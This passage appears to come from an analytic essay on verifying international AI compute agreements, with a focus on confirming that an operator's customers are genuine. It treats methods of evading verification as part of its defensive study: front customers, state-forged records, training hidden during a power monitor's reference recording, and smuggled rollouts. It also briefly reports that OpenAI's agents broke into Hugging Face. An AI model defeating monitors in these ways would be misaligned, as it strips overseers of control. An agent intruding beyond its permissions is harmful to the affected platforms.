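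OpenAI's study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), is more useful for checking independence. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used software to label about a million conversations after removing personal details. They tested the labels on a public set of chats so that nobody had to read private ones. To compare how people in different occupations used ChatGPT, they matched some accounts with outside employment data in a "clean room", a protected system in which neither side could browse the other's records. The clean room released results only for groups of at least 100 users.

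An inspector could use a clean room to find out how much of the traffic came from people who work for the operator or its suppliers. The answer could be a single percentage. But it would miss people whose jobs weren't in the employment data, and the inspector couldn't question the people counted. To follow up on a suspicious result, the inspector would have to look more closely at named accounts, which would end the privacy protection.

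### Comparing lists without showing them

A treaty inspector could use private set intersection, the method for finding names that appear on two secret lists, to protect its own secrets as well as the operator's. If the inspector's intelligence service has a list of suspected shell companies, showing it to the operator would warn those companies.

In one common method, software turns every name into a number. The operator raises its numbers to a secret power, the inspector does the same with a different secret power, and they exchange the results in shuffled order. Each then raises the numbers it received to its own secret power. In this small example, the operator's power is 3, the inspector's is 5, and both keep only the remainder after dividing by 23.

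| Name's number | Whose list | After the owner's power | After both powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Operator | 18 | 3 |
| 9 | Operator | 16 | 6 |
| 9 | Inspector | 8 | 6 |
| 13 | Inspector | 4 | 18 |

The number 6 appears on both lists, so the two have one name in common. The method works because the order of the powers makes no difference:

(9³)⁵ = (9⁵)³

Real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to work back to the names or the secret powers.

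The operator could leave its false customers off the list it enters, so the software would have to check the list against an earlier commitment. Exact matching also misses a firm whose name is spelled differently on the two lists, and the inspector learns nothing about names that don't match.

The inspector could also cheat, by entering the email addresses of a thousand dissidents to learn which ones have accounts. Releasing only the number of matches wouldn't prevent this, because the inspector could enter one real address and 999 invented ones to learn whether that one person has an account. Someone both sides trust would have to approve the inspector's list first.

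### Differential privacy

Even totals can expose people. If an operator reports 40 active accounts in a small border district in March and 39 in April, and one resident left the country at the end of March, anyone who knows this can guess that the resident had an account. Differential privacy adds random noise to prevent such guesses. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith set out the approach in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006). For any person and any set of possible results, it guarantees:

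P(result with the person's data) ≤ *e*^ε × P(result without it)

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy. With ε = 0.5, no result is more than about 1.65 times as likely with any one person's data as without it. If each person has one account, the operator can protect a count of accounts by adding noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε, or 2. The noise stays within 6 of zero 95 percent of the time, so a true count of 40 would usually come out between 34 and 46. The same error would be negligible in a national count of two million.

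Noise is much more damaging when the inspector wants to know how much computing customers use. The noise has to be large enough to hide the most that one account can contribute. If a single account may use up to 5 percent of the total, the scale of the noise is 5 / 0.5 = 10 percentage points, and the 95 percent margin is about 30 points either way. An inspector couldn't tell from such a report that one front customer was using 5 percent of the machines, because the method is designed to hide single accounts. An agreement could cap each account's contribution to the statistics, but then they would no longer show how much the heaviest users consume.

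The privacy loss also adds up. Twelve monthly reports at ε = 0.5 each bring the total to 6, which is a weak guarantee because *e*⁶ is about 400. Differential privacy would work for public statistics about free users in large regions. It shouldn't be used for business accounts, because the inspector is looking for a few large ones.

### Inspectors from a neutral body

Under a treaty, an international organization could inspect the files and report only its conclusions to the rival state. Users would then have less reason to fear the inspection, and the rival would learn no prices. But the rival would have to accept a verdict without seeing the evidence, and it couldn't easily compare the accounts with its own intelligence. The rival could tell the organization what it suspected, though this might reveal its sources.

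A neutral body's staff also come from particular countries, whose intelligence services could use the body to spy. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Intelligence services would be at least as tempted by a list of chatbot users.

### Secrets in chemical and nuclear inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear agreements run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have long dealt with trade secrets. The chemical treaty has a Confidentiality Annex, under which staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. A commission settles disputes over leaks. Under the annex, the organization that administers the treaty is not liable for a breach by its staff, so a company that lost a valuable process might receive nothing from the organization.

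Both regimes use managed access, which means letting inspectors in while limiting what they see. For inspections that one state demands of another, the chemical treaty permits the host to:

- remove sensitive papers and cover equipment;
- log off computers;
- restrict the analysis of a sample to whether listed chemicals are present;
- let inspectors choose a number or percentage of buildings at random instead of entering all of them.

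A host that refuses full access must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden part isn't being used for a violation. No state demanded one of these inspections in the treaty's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well the procedure would work between governments that distrust each other.

The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement lets a state keep especially sensitive design documents on its own premises, as long as inspectors can come back to examine them. States can also object to particular inspectors. The Additional Protocol, which gives the agency wider access, allows managed access to protect commercial secrets, but only if the agency can still give credible assurance that there is no undeclared nuclear material.

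The closest precedent for a sealed facility is the information barrier. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a way to check plutonium from dismantled weapons without revealing the weapons' design. An instrument would measure the material inside a closed container, and a barrier would turn the measurements into a red or green light. The project built prototypes, but the system never went into regular use. The three parties had trouble designing equipment that both protected the host's secrets and convinced the inspectors, even though the questions they had to settle were far simpler than what an AI request was for.

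The comparison fails because an AI operator's traffic contains its users' secrets. A chemical company or a state can agree to an inspection and negotiate the terms, since the secrets are mostly its own. Weapons inspectors measure materials, read plant records and interview staff, but they don't read private citizens' messages. An AI operator would be consenting on behalf of hundreds of millions of people, many of them in countries outside the treaty. Inspectors can also identify plutonium without knowing who owns it, but inspecting customer traffic means finding out who the customers are, and hiding names behind a barrier makes that harder.

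### Intolerable, or milder than what companies already do?

Some governments and users will probably find any such inspection intolerable. Wasil, Reed and colleagues note in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) that on-site inspections may raise concerns about privacy and sovereignty, and that a state's tolerance depends on how much it distrusts the other side and how much it fears AI. People who give their messages to a company haven't agreed to show them to a foreign government. Stein's argument about voluntary submission dealt with a domestic lawsuit and wouldn't reassure the exile. A later update could also replace a classifier that looks for AI research with one that looks for criticism of a president, if the host's government also wanted this.

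The opposing argument is that operators already run software over customers' conversations to detect misuse, and employees read some of the conversations it flags. The News Plaintiffs say OpenAI had assembled a set of 78 million ChatGPT conversations by June 2023 for its own tests, almost four times the sample that it later fought to withhold. They also quote OpenAI's explanation that it keeps chats for 30 days even when they are marked for deletion. A sealed facility would examine a smaller share of the traffic and show the text to no one outside.

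This argument depends heavily on the size of the sample. Chatterji and colleagues put ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 at roughly 2.5 billion messages a day. If an inspector drew 3,000 messages a month at random, each would have about a 1 in 25 million chance of being selected, and someone who sent ten a day could expect to be checked about once every 7,000 years. Under Cankaya's plan to screen millions of workloads a day, the same person could expect a check at least once every 250 days or so. To minimize intrusion, an agreement should start with the smaller sample and increase it only for accounts that have raised suspicion.

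For sampled text, the case for the sealed check seems stronger, provided that both sides inspect every new classifier and the host can refuse one. Nobody abroad would learn what the exile wrote or that she had an account. But the argument doesn't extend to account audits. An inspector who wants evidence of independence has to do things a sealed computer can't, such as visit an office or ask an employee about a scheduling program, and so has to learn some names.

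The risk to privacy and trade secrets looks acceptable for large companies. A business can sign a contract that permits an audit, a neutral inspector can keep the business's prices from competitors, and the operator can count any business that refuses as unverified. Private individuals should not have to identify themselves to a rival state. Their own government or a neutral body could check them, or they could use credentials that hide their names. The rival would then have weaker evidence about free and low-cost accounts, where hidden work is already hardest to find.

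## How much do the checks prove together when a state may be cheating?

A false claim could pass any one of the checks, so an inspector would use several and hope that no false claim passes them all. How well this works depends on who controls the records. When an auditor examines a private company in the auditor's own country, the bank, the company register and the internet carrier have no particular reason to lie for the company. When a rival state examines an operator backed by its own government, that government may be able to order all three to lie.

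### Two settings

| Evidence | Private company audited at home | State-backed operator checked by a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Bank records | A bank that falsifies them risks prosecution | The state can order its own banks to falsify them, but not a foreign customer's bank |
| Company registers and identity documents | The government usually gains nothing from the company's lie | The state can register companies and people that don't exist |
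| Internet traffic | Carriers are separate businesses | The state can instruct domestic carriers, while foreign ones keep their own records |
| Cloud companies that resell the model | Independent, though some are investors | Domestic ones answer to the same government |
| Employees | Can report a violation to a regulator | May go to prison for telling a foreign inspector |

The right-hand column also applies outside China. A Chinese inspector examining Anthropic would find that its banks are American, and so are the cloud companies that bring in about half its revenue.

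Domestic checks aren't fully independent either. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. OpenAI paid for the $400,000 worth of tokens used in the investigation, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). California has since passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. The AI Futures Project points out that a company could also bribe officials to ignore a violation, but thinks this would be easier to catch under a numerical limit than under rules that rely on assessors' judgment.

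### Multiplying the odds

Suppose an inspector thinks an operator's claim about its customers is as likely to be true as false, so the odds are 1 to 1. Suppose also that a true claim passes any given check 90 percent of the time and a false claim passes 18 percent of the time. A pass is then five times as likely if the claim is true, so it multiplies the odds by 5. If the claim passes four independent checks, for example of payments, accounts, sampled requests and network traffic, the inspector multiplies the odds by:

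5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625

The checks are independent if a false claim that passes one is no more likely than any other false claim to pass the next. They are not independent if all four use records that one ministry controls. A false claim then passes all four or fails all four, depending on how well the ministry forged the records. Once the claim has passed one check, passing the other three adds no evidence, and the odds are still only 5 to 1.

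The table shows how likely the claim is to be true after it passes all four checks, for inspectors who start with different opinions. In the middle column, the four checks use two independent sets of records, so the multiplier is 25.

| Chance before the checks | Four independent checks (×625) | Two independent sources (×25) | One source (×5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.98% | 99.6% | 98% |
| 50% | 99.8% | 96% | 83% |
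| 10% | 98.6% | 74% | 36% |

Even a very suspicious inspector ends up nearly convinced of the claim if the checks are independent. But if the checks all depend on one source, an inspector who was 10 percent confident in the claim beforehand should still think it is probably false, while one who was 90 percent confident sees little reason to worry. Two governments could therefore reason correctly from the same results and reach opposite conclusions.

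An inspector usually won't know whether the state has coordinated the records. Let *q* be the chance that a state behind a false claim has forged everything well enough to pass as often as a true claim would. If it hasn't, the checks work independently. Passing all four then multiplies the odds by:

1 / (*q* + (1 − *q*) / 625)

If *q* is 1 percent, the multiplier falls from 625 to about 86. At 10 percent it is about 10, and at 20 percent about 5. The multiplier can never exceed 1/*q*, so adding more checks of the same kind hardly helps. Adding one record that the state can't alter strengthens the evidence more than adding several alterable ones.

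The inspector also shouldn't require an operator to pass every check. If honest operators pass each check 90 percent of the time, about a third of them would fail at least one of four independent checks. A failure is about eight times as likely if the claim is false, but three passes would outweigh one failure, and the four results together would still multiply the odds that the claim is true by about 15.

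### Checks that share a weakness

Checks can depend on each other even when no government interferes. A well-built front customer has a real bank account, registration and office, so it tends to pass the payment check and the account audit for the same reason. The inspector therefore shouldn't multiply by 5 for each check as if the two were independent.

A monitor can take its own measurements and still depend on the operator for the data it uses to judge them. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* describes a monitor that measures a processor's electric current from outside. The monitor learns what permitted work looks like from a reference recording of idle time and inference, then raises an alarm when the current looks different. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. But if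 the operator secretly runs training during the reference recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal. It then misses hidden training without raising false alarms that would reveal the problem.

Coordinated forgery would be harder if banks, carriers and company registers gave the inspector hashes of their records every month, much as the operator commits to its traffic in Cankaya's design. A state could then no longer forge records afterwards to fit the inspector's questions. It would have to keep its forgeries consistent across all these institutions from the start, which a well-planned program might manage but a hasty cover-up probably would not.

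### Customers abroad

Foreign customers are the best source of evidence that a state can't easily control. Suppose the shipping firm from the earlier examples is Dutch and the operator is Chinese. The firm's bank, company registration and internet provider are in the Netherlands, and its employees can talk to an inspector without Beijing's permission. A foreign cloud company that resells the model could also supply its own list of customers and payments.

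Customers in the inspector's own country are better still, because its government can order their banks to trace where the money came from. But this evidence mainly convinces the inspector. The operator's government could reply that the inspector's government had told the firms to deny being customers, so evidence from third countries would matter in any public dispute. It would matter even more if the two rivals had banned each other's AI services.

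A service with mostly domestic customers offers much less of this evidence. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company that has slowed down, customers use 51 percent of the computing. If 80 percent of that served foreigners and the inspector could confirm all the foreign use, domestic records would be the only evidence for about 10 percent of the company's computing. If only 10 percent served foreigners, domestic records would be the only evidence for 46 percent. An honest operator with nearly all domestic customers would therefore look much more suspicious than one that serves mostly foreigners.

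The inspector can't assume that domestic accounts are as genuine as foreign ones, because an operator that understood the method would put its false accounts at home. Some domestic customers can be checked through their connections abroad. A German company's factory in Shanghai, for example, reports its software spending to its parent, whose auditors are in Germany. The inspector may have to visit the other customers. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* proposes that the United States and China could inspect sites at random or because of a particular suspicion. The proposal concerns secret training spread over many sites, but an inspector could visit a suspicious customer the same way. The host state would still control visas and could use any delay to prepare the customer.

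Foreign evidence has limits too. A state can set up front companies overseas, as intelligence services have long done. A foreign bank would honestly confirm the front company's payments, and a foreign carrier would accurately record traffic relayed through a rented server.

### How many people would have to keep the secret?

Whistleblowers and spies can expose cheating that doesn't show up in records, but their usefulness depends on how many people know about it. The table gives rough estimates of how many people would have to conspire to hide about 5 percent of a large operator's computing.

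| False claim | Private company | State-backed operator |
|---|---|---|
| Internal work under external accounts | 10–30 people in research, billing and logging; perhaps no outside institution | The same people, plus 10–20 officials; a register and a bank, if the inspector checks identities |
| Front customers | 20–60 people, including the fronts' staff; several shell companies, whose banks need not know | 50–200 people; shell companies and perhaps an intelligence service |
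| Colluding customers | 10–30 people at the operator and 5–20 at each customer; at least one real firm | Similar numbers, but the state can order firms it owns to take part |
| Genuine traffic put to a forbidden use | 5–30 people who prepare training data; no outside institution | The same, with no help needed from the state |

These numbers are guesses, but they allow a comparison. If each of *n* people independently has a 1 percent chance of exposing the scheme in a given year, the probability that it stays secret that year is 0.99^*n*. For 40 people at a private company, that is 67 percent. A state might need 100 people, but it can choose loyal ones and threaten them. If each has only a 0.1 percent chance of exposing the scheme, the probability that it stays secret is 90 percent. In this example, the state's scheme is safer because the lower risk per person outweighs the larger number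 of people.

Researchers disagree about how well whistleblower programs and interviews would work. Scher and Thiergart consider both likely to be effective and note that they have strong precedents. Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear, because whistleblowing depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices, and interviews depend on how well accomplices can lie. Baker and colleagues' caution seems right for a state-backed operator. Research agents would also reduce the numbers in the table, because an agent that writes and disguises requests replaces engineers who might have talked.

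Intelligence services don't need the other state's permission to gather evidence. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in the 2025 Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, think intelligence gathering is of limited use for monitoring computations, because states can't reliably learn the details of each other's computing. They think it is more useful for following broad developments, such as investment in computing or power plants. But much of the evidence about customers is outside the data center. A spy who learns that a customer's director works for the operator's government has found strong evidence against that customer without seeing any of its requests. Baker and colleagues warn that other countries may find it hard to verify what the spy reports.

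### The 6 percent estimate

Dean and Larsen argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error in a company's disclosure to about 6 percent, "even under significant adversarial pressure". They list seven attacks. Five affect the records of what ran on the machines, and two affect how the company turns those records into public totals. Of the seven, they worry most that the company could use outside computing or classify capabilities work as something else.

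The proposal assumes that the company logs all its computing and that an independent auditor verifies the disclosure. It also needs a way to punish false reports. Dean and Larsen would begin by putting the disclosures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move them as soon as possible to financial filings or a new regulation with real liability. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check their own companies more carefully to avoid signing something false, but they acknowledge that executives could lie.

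Those assumptions fit a company subject to courts and regulators it doesn't control, but not a hostile state, which might control the auditor, protect the executives and write the law. For domestic rules, the AI Futures Project thinks auditors embedded in companies and backed by government enforcement should be enough. A company would find software-based proofs hard to break unless it physically tampered with its own data centers, which the group considers unlikely. For an international agreement, the group says verification must "scale to nation-state actors", which have better physical access and can attack supply chains. It therefore calls for more robust hardware, such as network taps. It also expects the United States and China to have more trouble agreeing on auditors than either would have choosing its own.

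So the 6 percent figure shouldn't be applied to a treaty between rivals. Better hardware would make it harder for a state to misreport what its machines did, but it wouldn't show whether a domestic customer was independent.

Even a 6 percent error may be large. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15 percent of computing from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration in which AI improves AI) by about a year. If the error is a share of all computing, a company that reported 15 percent could be using 21 percent for capabilities research, 40 percent more than the limit.

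### Two layered schemes

Baker and colleagues and the Oxford report both combine several kinds of verification, but in different ways. Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers:

- security features built into AI chips;
- taps on the network between chips;
- sensors that measure things such as power use;
- whistleblower programs;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

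They think each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. Harack and colleagues expect less of any single tool, so they combine tools that make up for each other's weaknesses. One of their main schemes needs both special verification hardware in data centers and a separate data center that both sides have verified. They also pessimistically assume that developers can train large models across many small sites, that algorithms improve quickly, that militaries and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover even that work.

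The two reports largely agree about timing. Harack and colleagues conclude that states couldn't verify rules on data center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues say whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence could offer some assurance with little preparation, but they expect cheaters to be able to get around the chip and sensor layers until research advances substantially. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, infers in the summary *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites.

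Baker and colleagues' scheme provides much less redundancy for checking customer identity. Only whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence can reveal who owns a customer, and the first two depend on whether people under the suspected state's control will talk. If those people all fear the same police force, silence from several of them is little more evidence of compliance than silence from one. Harack and colleagues' hardware has the same gap, so either scheme would also need evidence from foreign customers, banks and carriers.

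### What a small error amounts to

An operator with computing equal to one million Nvidia H100 processors has 8.76 billion GPU-hours a year if they run constantly. The table shows how much work an error could hide, first as a share of the whole fleet and then as a share of customer traffic that uses 51 percent of the fleet.

| Error | GPU-hours a year, share of the fleet | Equivalent number of processors | GPU-hours a year, share of customer traffic |
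|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88 million | 10,000 | 45 million |
| 5% | 438 million | 50,000 | 223 million |
| 6% | 526 million | 60,000 | 268 million |
| 10% | 876 million | 100,000 | 447 million |

A project that Baker and colleagues would count as large-scale, such as 5,000 processors running for three months, would use about 11 million GPU-hours. An error of 1 percent of the fleet could hide eight projects of that size in a year, and an error of 10 percent could hide about 80.

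This counts only machines that the inspector knows about. Lifland distinguishes between tricking auditors about how a company divides its known computing and doing prohibited work on computing they can't monitor. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US–China agreement. The project estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. If the other 1.5 percent of a million processors stayed hidden, they would supply another 131 million GPU-hours a year, and customer records would not help an inspector find those processors.

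A total can also be accurate enough and still miss the most important work. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that verifying only overall quantities, such as the ratio of training to inference, is not enough to prevent covert AI development. Rollouts, for example, would count as inference even if the operator trained on them elsewhere. To stop developers from smuggling rollouts past network taps, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests using recomputation to reduce the capacity of covert channels (ways to hide data in ordinary output) to below 0.01 percent. But an operator that can pose as a customer doesn't need a covert channel. It can request the rollouts through a front customer's account, and they will leave the data center as ordinary answers that pass recomputation.

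## Could an agreement work without knowing who the users are?

Negotiators could write the rules so that an operator gains less from inventing customers. They could require doubtful traffic to count against the research limit, or restrict what the machines do so that it matters less who uses them. Each approach leaves some question about users unanswered, and some are expensive for honest operators.

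### Counting unproven traffic as research

Under a default rule, any traffic that the operator can't trace to independent users counts as its own. Suppose an agreement limits capabilities research to 20 percent of a company's computing, and customers use 51 percent, as in Dean and Larsen's example of a company that has slowed down. If the company can't prove that a fraction *u* of its customer traffic is external, the percentage of its computing left for research is:

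20 − 51 × *u*

The table applies this to three invented operators, all of them honest.

| Operator | Customer traffic it can prove | Unproven traffic, as a share of all computing | Left for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells mainly to large businesses | 90% | 5.1% | 14.9% |
| Sells to businesses and individuals | 80% | 10.2% | 9.8% |
| Runs a popular free chatbot | 50% | 25.5% | Nothing, and it exceeds the limit by 5.5 points |

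The rule requires the operator to show that an account is genuine, so an inspector who suspects an account no longer has to show that it is false. Disguising research as free use would gain the operator nothing, because the traffic would count against the limit either way. To cheat, the operator would need front companies that could pass an audit, which take more people and money to maintain.

The rule is hardest on free services and on people who value their privacy. An operator breaks the limit once about 39 percent of its customer traffic is unproven, even if it does no research. The chatbot company in the table would have to turn users away or ask for their passports, and the exile who edits news articles would have to identify herself or lose the service.

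An agreement could soften this by ignoring a fixed amount of unproven traffic, for example 10 percent of all computing. The second operator would then get back nearly its whole research allowance. But the first operator has only 5.1 percentage points of genuine unproven traffic, so it could hide another 4.9 points of research and exceed the research limit by about a quarter. Operators with less genuine unproven traffic could hide more research this way.

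In a treaty, the rule would also give the inspector's government a reason to reject genuine customers, since each rejection would reduce the research its rival could do. The parties would have to agree beforehand on what evidence is sufficient, and probably let a neutral body decide disputed cases. They would still argue about who the users are, but any dispute that nobody could settle would be decided against the operator.

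### Sites that run only approved models

An agreement could instead designate some data centers as inference-only. The operator would register the models and the code that runs them, and the site could run nothing else. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) lists sampled recomputation and cryptographic proofs among the possible checks. Anthropic's prototype is an early example of such proofs. An inspector would also have to account for any computing the operator hadn't declared.

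Sensors could watch for training between these checks. The electric-current monitor in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* detected all 188 episodes in which an operator alternated hidden training with declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate well, but if the rate held at a site with 100,000 processors, the inspector would get about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The monitor would need to raise far fewer false alarms, or be used only to choose which machines to check by other means.

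Honest operators couldn't adapt a model for a customer at such a site without getting the new version approved, and even an urgent security fix to the serving code might have to wait for approval.

This would prevent any customer, real or invented, from using the site for training. But an approved model can still produce synthetic data and do research. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that current prototypes of inference-only checks would probably do little to slow reinforcement learning, because so much of it consists of rollouts.

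An inspector could check whether the model's answers were being used for training without knowing who had requested them. If training were allowed only at separate sites, the operator could commit to its training data before using it, and the inspector could search that data for text that the inference-only sites had produced. Paraphrasing would make this text much harder to recognize. The United Nations brief lists the origin of training data among the things that outsiders could verify now or soon.

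Following the answers wouldn't catch research agents, because an idea for a better algorithm need not appear in any training data. Cankaya's system is meant to check both models and scaffolds, the programs around models that let them use tools and work as agents. Negotiators could require every approved model and scaffold to refuse AI research requests from anyone. The user's identity would then be irrelevant, but universities and start-ups would lose a useful tool, and an operator could still disguise its research as ordinary programming. Customers also often run agents on their own computers, where a site's list of approved scaffolds has no effect.

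### Limiting the data that moves between chips

Large training runs use thousands of chips divided into groups. Each group works on different text, and the groups then exchange gradients, which show how each weight should change. Groups that answer requests exchange much less data, since they mainly receive prompts and send answers. An agreement could therefore allow enough data to flow between groups for inference but not for a large training run.

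Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimated how much bandwidth training and inference need for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. Its gradients take up about 1.34 terabytes, so if a training step lasts ten seconds, a group of GPUs has to send and receive a total of roughly 270 gigabytes per second. A group of 72 GPUs answering text requests needs only about 1.4 megabytes per second.

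The two also built a small prototype in a project supervised by MIRI's Aaron Scher. It used four GPUs in two machines, and they measured the traffic between the machines.

| Work | Traffic between the machines |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2–3 gigabytes per second |
| Training that exchanges results only every 500 steps | Usually none, with bursts of 150–200 megabytes per second |
| Answering text requests | About 10 kilobytes per second |
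| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second |

A limit of 1 megabyte per second would let the inference through and make the training impractically slow. But the prototype ran entirely in software on the operator's machines, so the operator could easily falsify its readings. Loading a model onto the machines also exceeded the limit, so a real system would need an exception or a trusted way to load approved models.

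Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a more elaborate design based on physical devices. The design would divide a data center into pods of about 72 GPUs and limit each pod to 125 megabytes per second in each direction. A router would send every request to a random pod, which would make it hard to use several pods as successive stages of one training run. Cameras and spot inspections would guard against hidden connections.

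Lucid Computing estimates that training a model ten times the size of today's largest would take at least 350 times as much GPU time under these restrictions. In one of its examples, a run that would normally take 69 million GPU-hours would take 26 billion, or about four years on 720,000 GPUs. The company used Claude to produce the estimate and hasn't yet built the design or had anyone try to defeat it. If operators negotiated a limit ten times higher, the increase in GPU time would be ten times smaller.

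Honest operators would have to reorganize their services. A pod could only answer requests, so an agent's web searches and programs would have to run elsewhere. Each message might go to a different pod, so it would have to include the whole conversation. Lucid Computing expects ordinary text services to need only modest changes, but research that depends on custom code or interactive debugging would be disrupted much more. Random routing might also slow the service when it is busy.

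Neither design is meant to stop someone from training a small model inside one group of chips, and neither has been shown to stop reinforcement learning. Rollouts are mostly text, so they fit within any limit that lets answers through to customers.

Counting bytes also doesn't distinguish the shipping firm from the operator's research agent. In Lucid Computing's design, the router isn't supposed to record or analyze requests. This is good for the exile, because nobody would need her name or messages. If an agreement aimed only to prevent much larger models, counting bytes might be enough. An inspector who also had to enforce a limit on research would still need to find out who the customers were.

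### Limiting all computing or shutting sites down

A limit on a company's total computing would apply to both customers and researchers, so the operator would gain nothing by mislabeling one as the other. The United Nations brief argues that computing is suitable for verification partly because outsiders can measure it and only a few companies have a lot of it.

The drawback is that the limit would have to be very low. In Dean and Larsen's example, the company uses 66 percent of its computing for capabilities work and 19 percent for customers before slowing down, not counting the customer traffic it trains on. If the inspector couldn't check how the company divided its computing, the only way to guarantee that research stayed below 20 percent of the original total would be to switch off four-fifths of the machines. The company could then keep serving its existing customers only by giving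 up nearly everything else. It could also drop the customers and spend all its remaining computing on research without breaking the limit.

With a verified division, the company could meet the same limit while keeping every machine on, and use just over half of them for customers. Checking customers and doing without the checks are both expensive and intrusive.

If a site is shut down, there are no users to identify. David (in Somerville) describes a pause that begins with closures, with verification tools later allowing data centers to turn back on. Governments would probably want exceptions for hospitals and emergency services during the pause. The inspector would then have to check who was really using the exempt machines, though there would be far fewer users to examine. Neither a limit nor a shutdown would affect chips that the inspector didn't know about.

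### Should inference-only checks come first?

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes Plan A, a scenario in which humanity delays superintelligence (AI smarter than people in every way) until 2040. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the United States and China would declare their computing, and the whole world would temporarily pause new training runs, probably with the help of inference-only verification. Lui writes that Plan A recommends moving to verified training afterwards.

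The practical argument for this order is that inference is probably easier to verify. An inspector checking permitted training has to establish what a run did and whether it stayed within agreed restrictions, such as a cap on computing. A reply in the comments on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, the version of Cankaya's paper on the forum LessWrong, recommends starting with inference and auditing finished models until training verification is ready. Services could also stay open, which would make the pause easier for governments to accept.

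Lui warns against putting all or most of the technical and political effort into inference-only verification. In her account, inference-only checks could support a global pause on training, while training verification would let some training continue. If researchers developed inference-only checks alone, governments that rejected a complete pause would have no good way to check a partial one. She isn't calling for researchers to go straight to training verification, however.

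Reinforcement learning poses another problem. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that inference-only checks would need at least one of three stronger measures to slow training substantially: accounting for more than 95 percent of a site's computation or memory, erasing memory every few minutes, or much more exact recomputation. When the essay first appeared, its author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards, but a later note says that developing them on short notice is feasible. The essay estimates that such measures could gain at least a year if governments introduced them early enough, but possibly much less if AI was already inventing new training methods quickly.

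Lifland objects to any plan that delays training runs but lets research continue. Researchers would keep finding better algorithms without being able to use them in large models, which he calls a "software overhang". Progress could jump when training resumed, and someone could steal the unused ideas in the meantime. So he favors limiting the computing used for research, for example to 10 percent, which requires verified disclosures. A defender of inference-only checks could reply that a pause can be worthwhile without stopping every idea, and that Plan A also calls for a pause on capabilities research. But a pause on research is harder to enforce than a pause on training, because research agents can work at an inference-only site.

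The two proposals share authors. Lifland, Dean and Larsen all co-wrote *AI 2040*. Dean and Larsen expect a year's delay from limiting research computing to be insufficient by itself, and want governments to use the year to establish a more durable agreement. Candidates include Plan A and Plan S, which is a complete and lasting pause. *AI 2040*, which proposes Plan A, predicts that such a pause would collapse within years or decades, and that the risk of a secret project would grow the longer it lasted.

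In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (December 1, 2026), Lifland called for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then negotiating Plan A or Plan S. He was responding to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

Starting with inference-only checks seems reasonable if all declared training has stopped. A front customer could still obtain rollouts, but the operator would need hidden chips to train on them. Once an agreement allowed some verified training again, those rollouts would become much more useful, and the inspector would have more reason to find out who had requested them. The pause in training would therefore be the time to develop customer checks.
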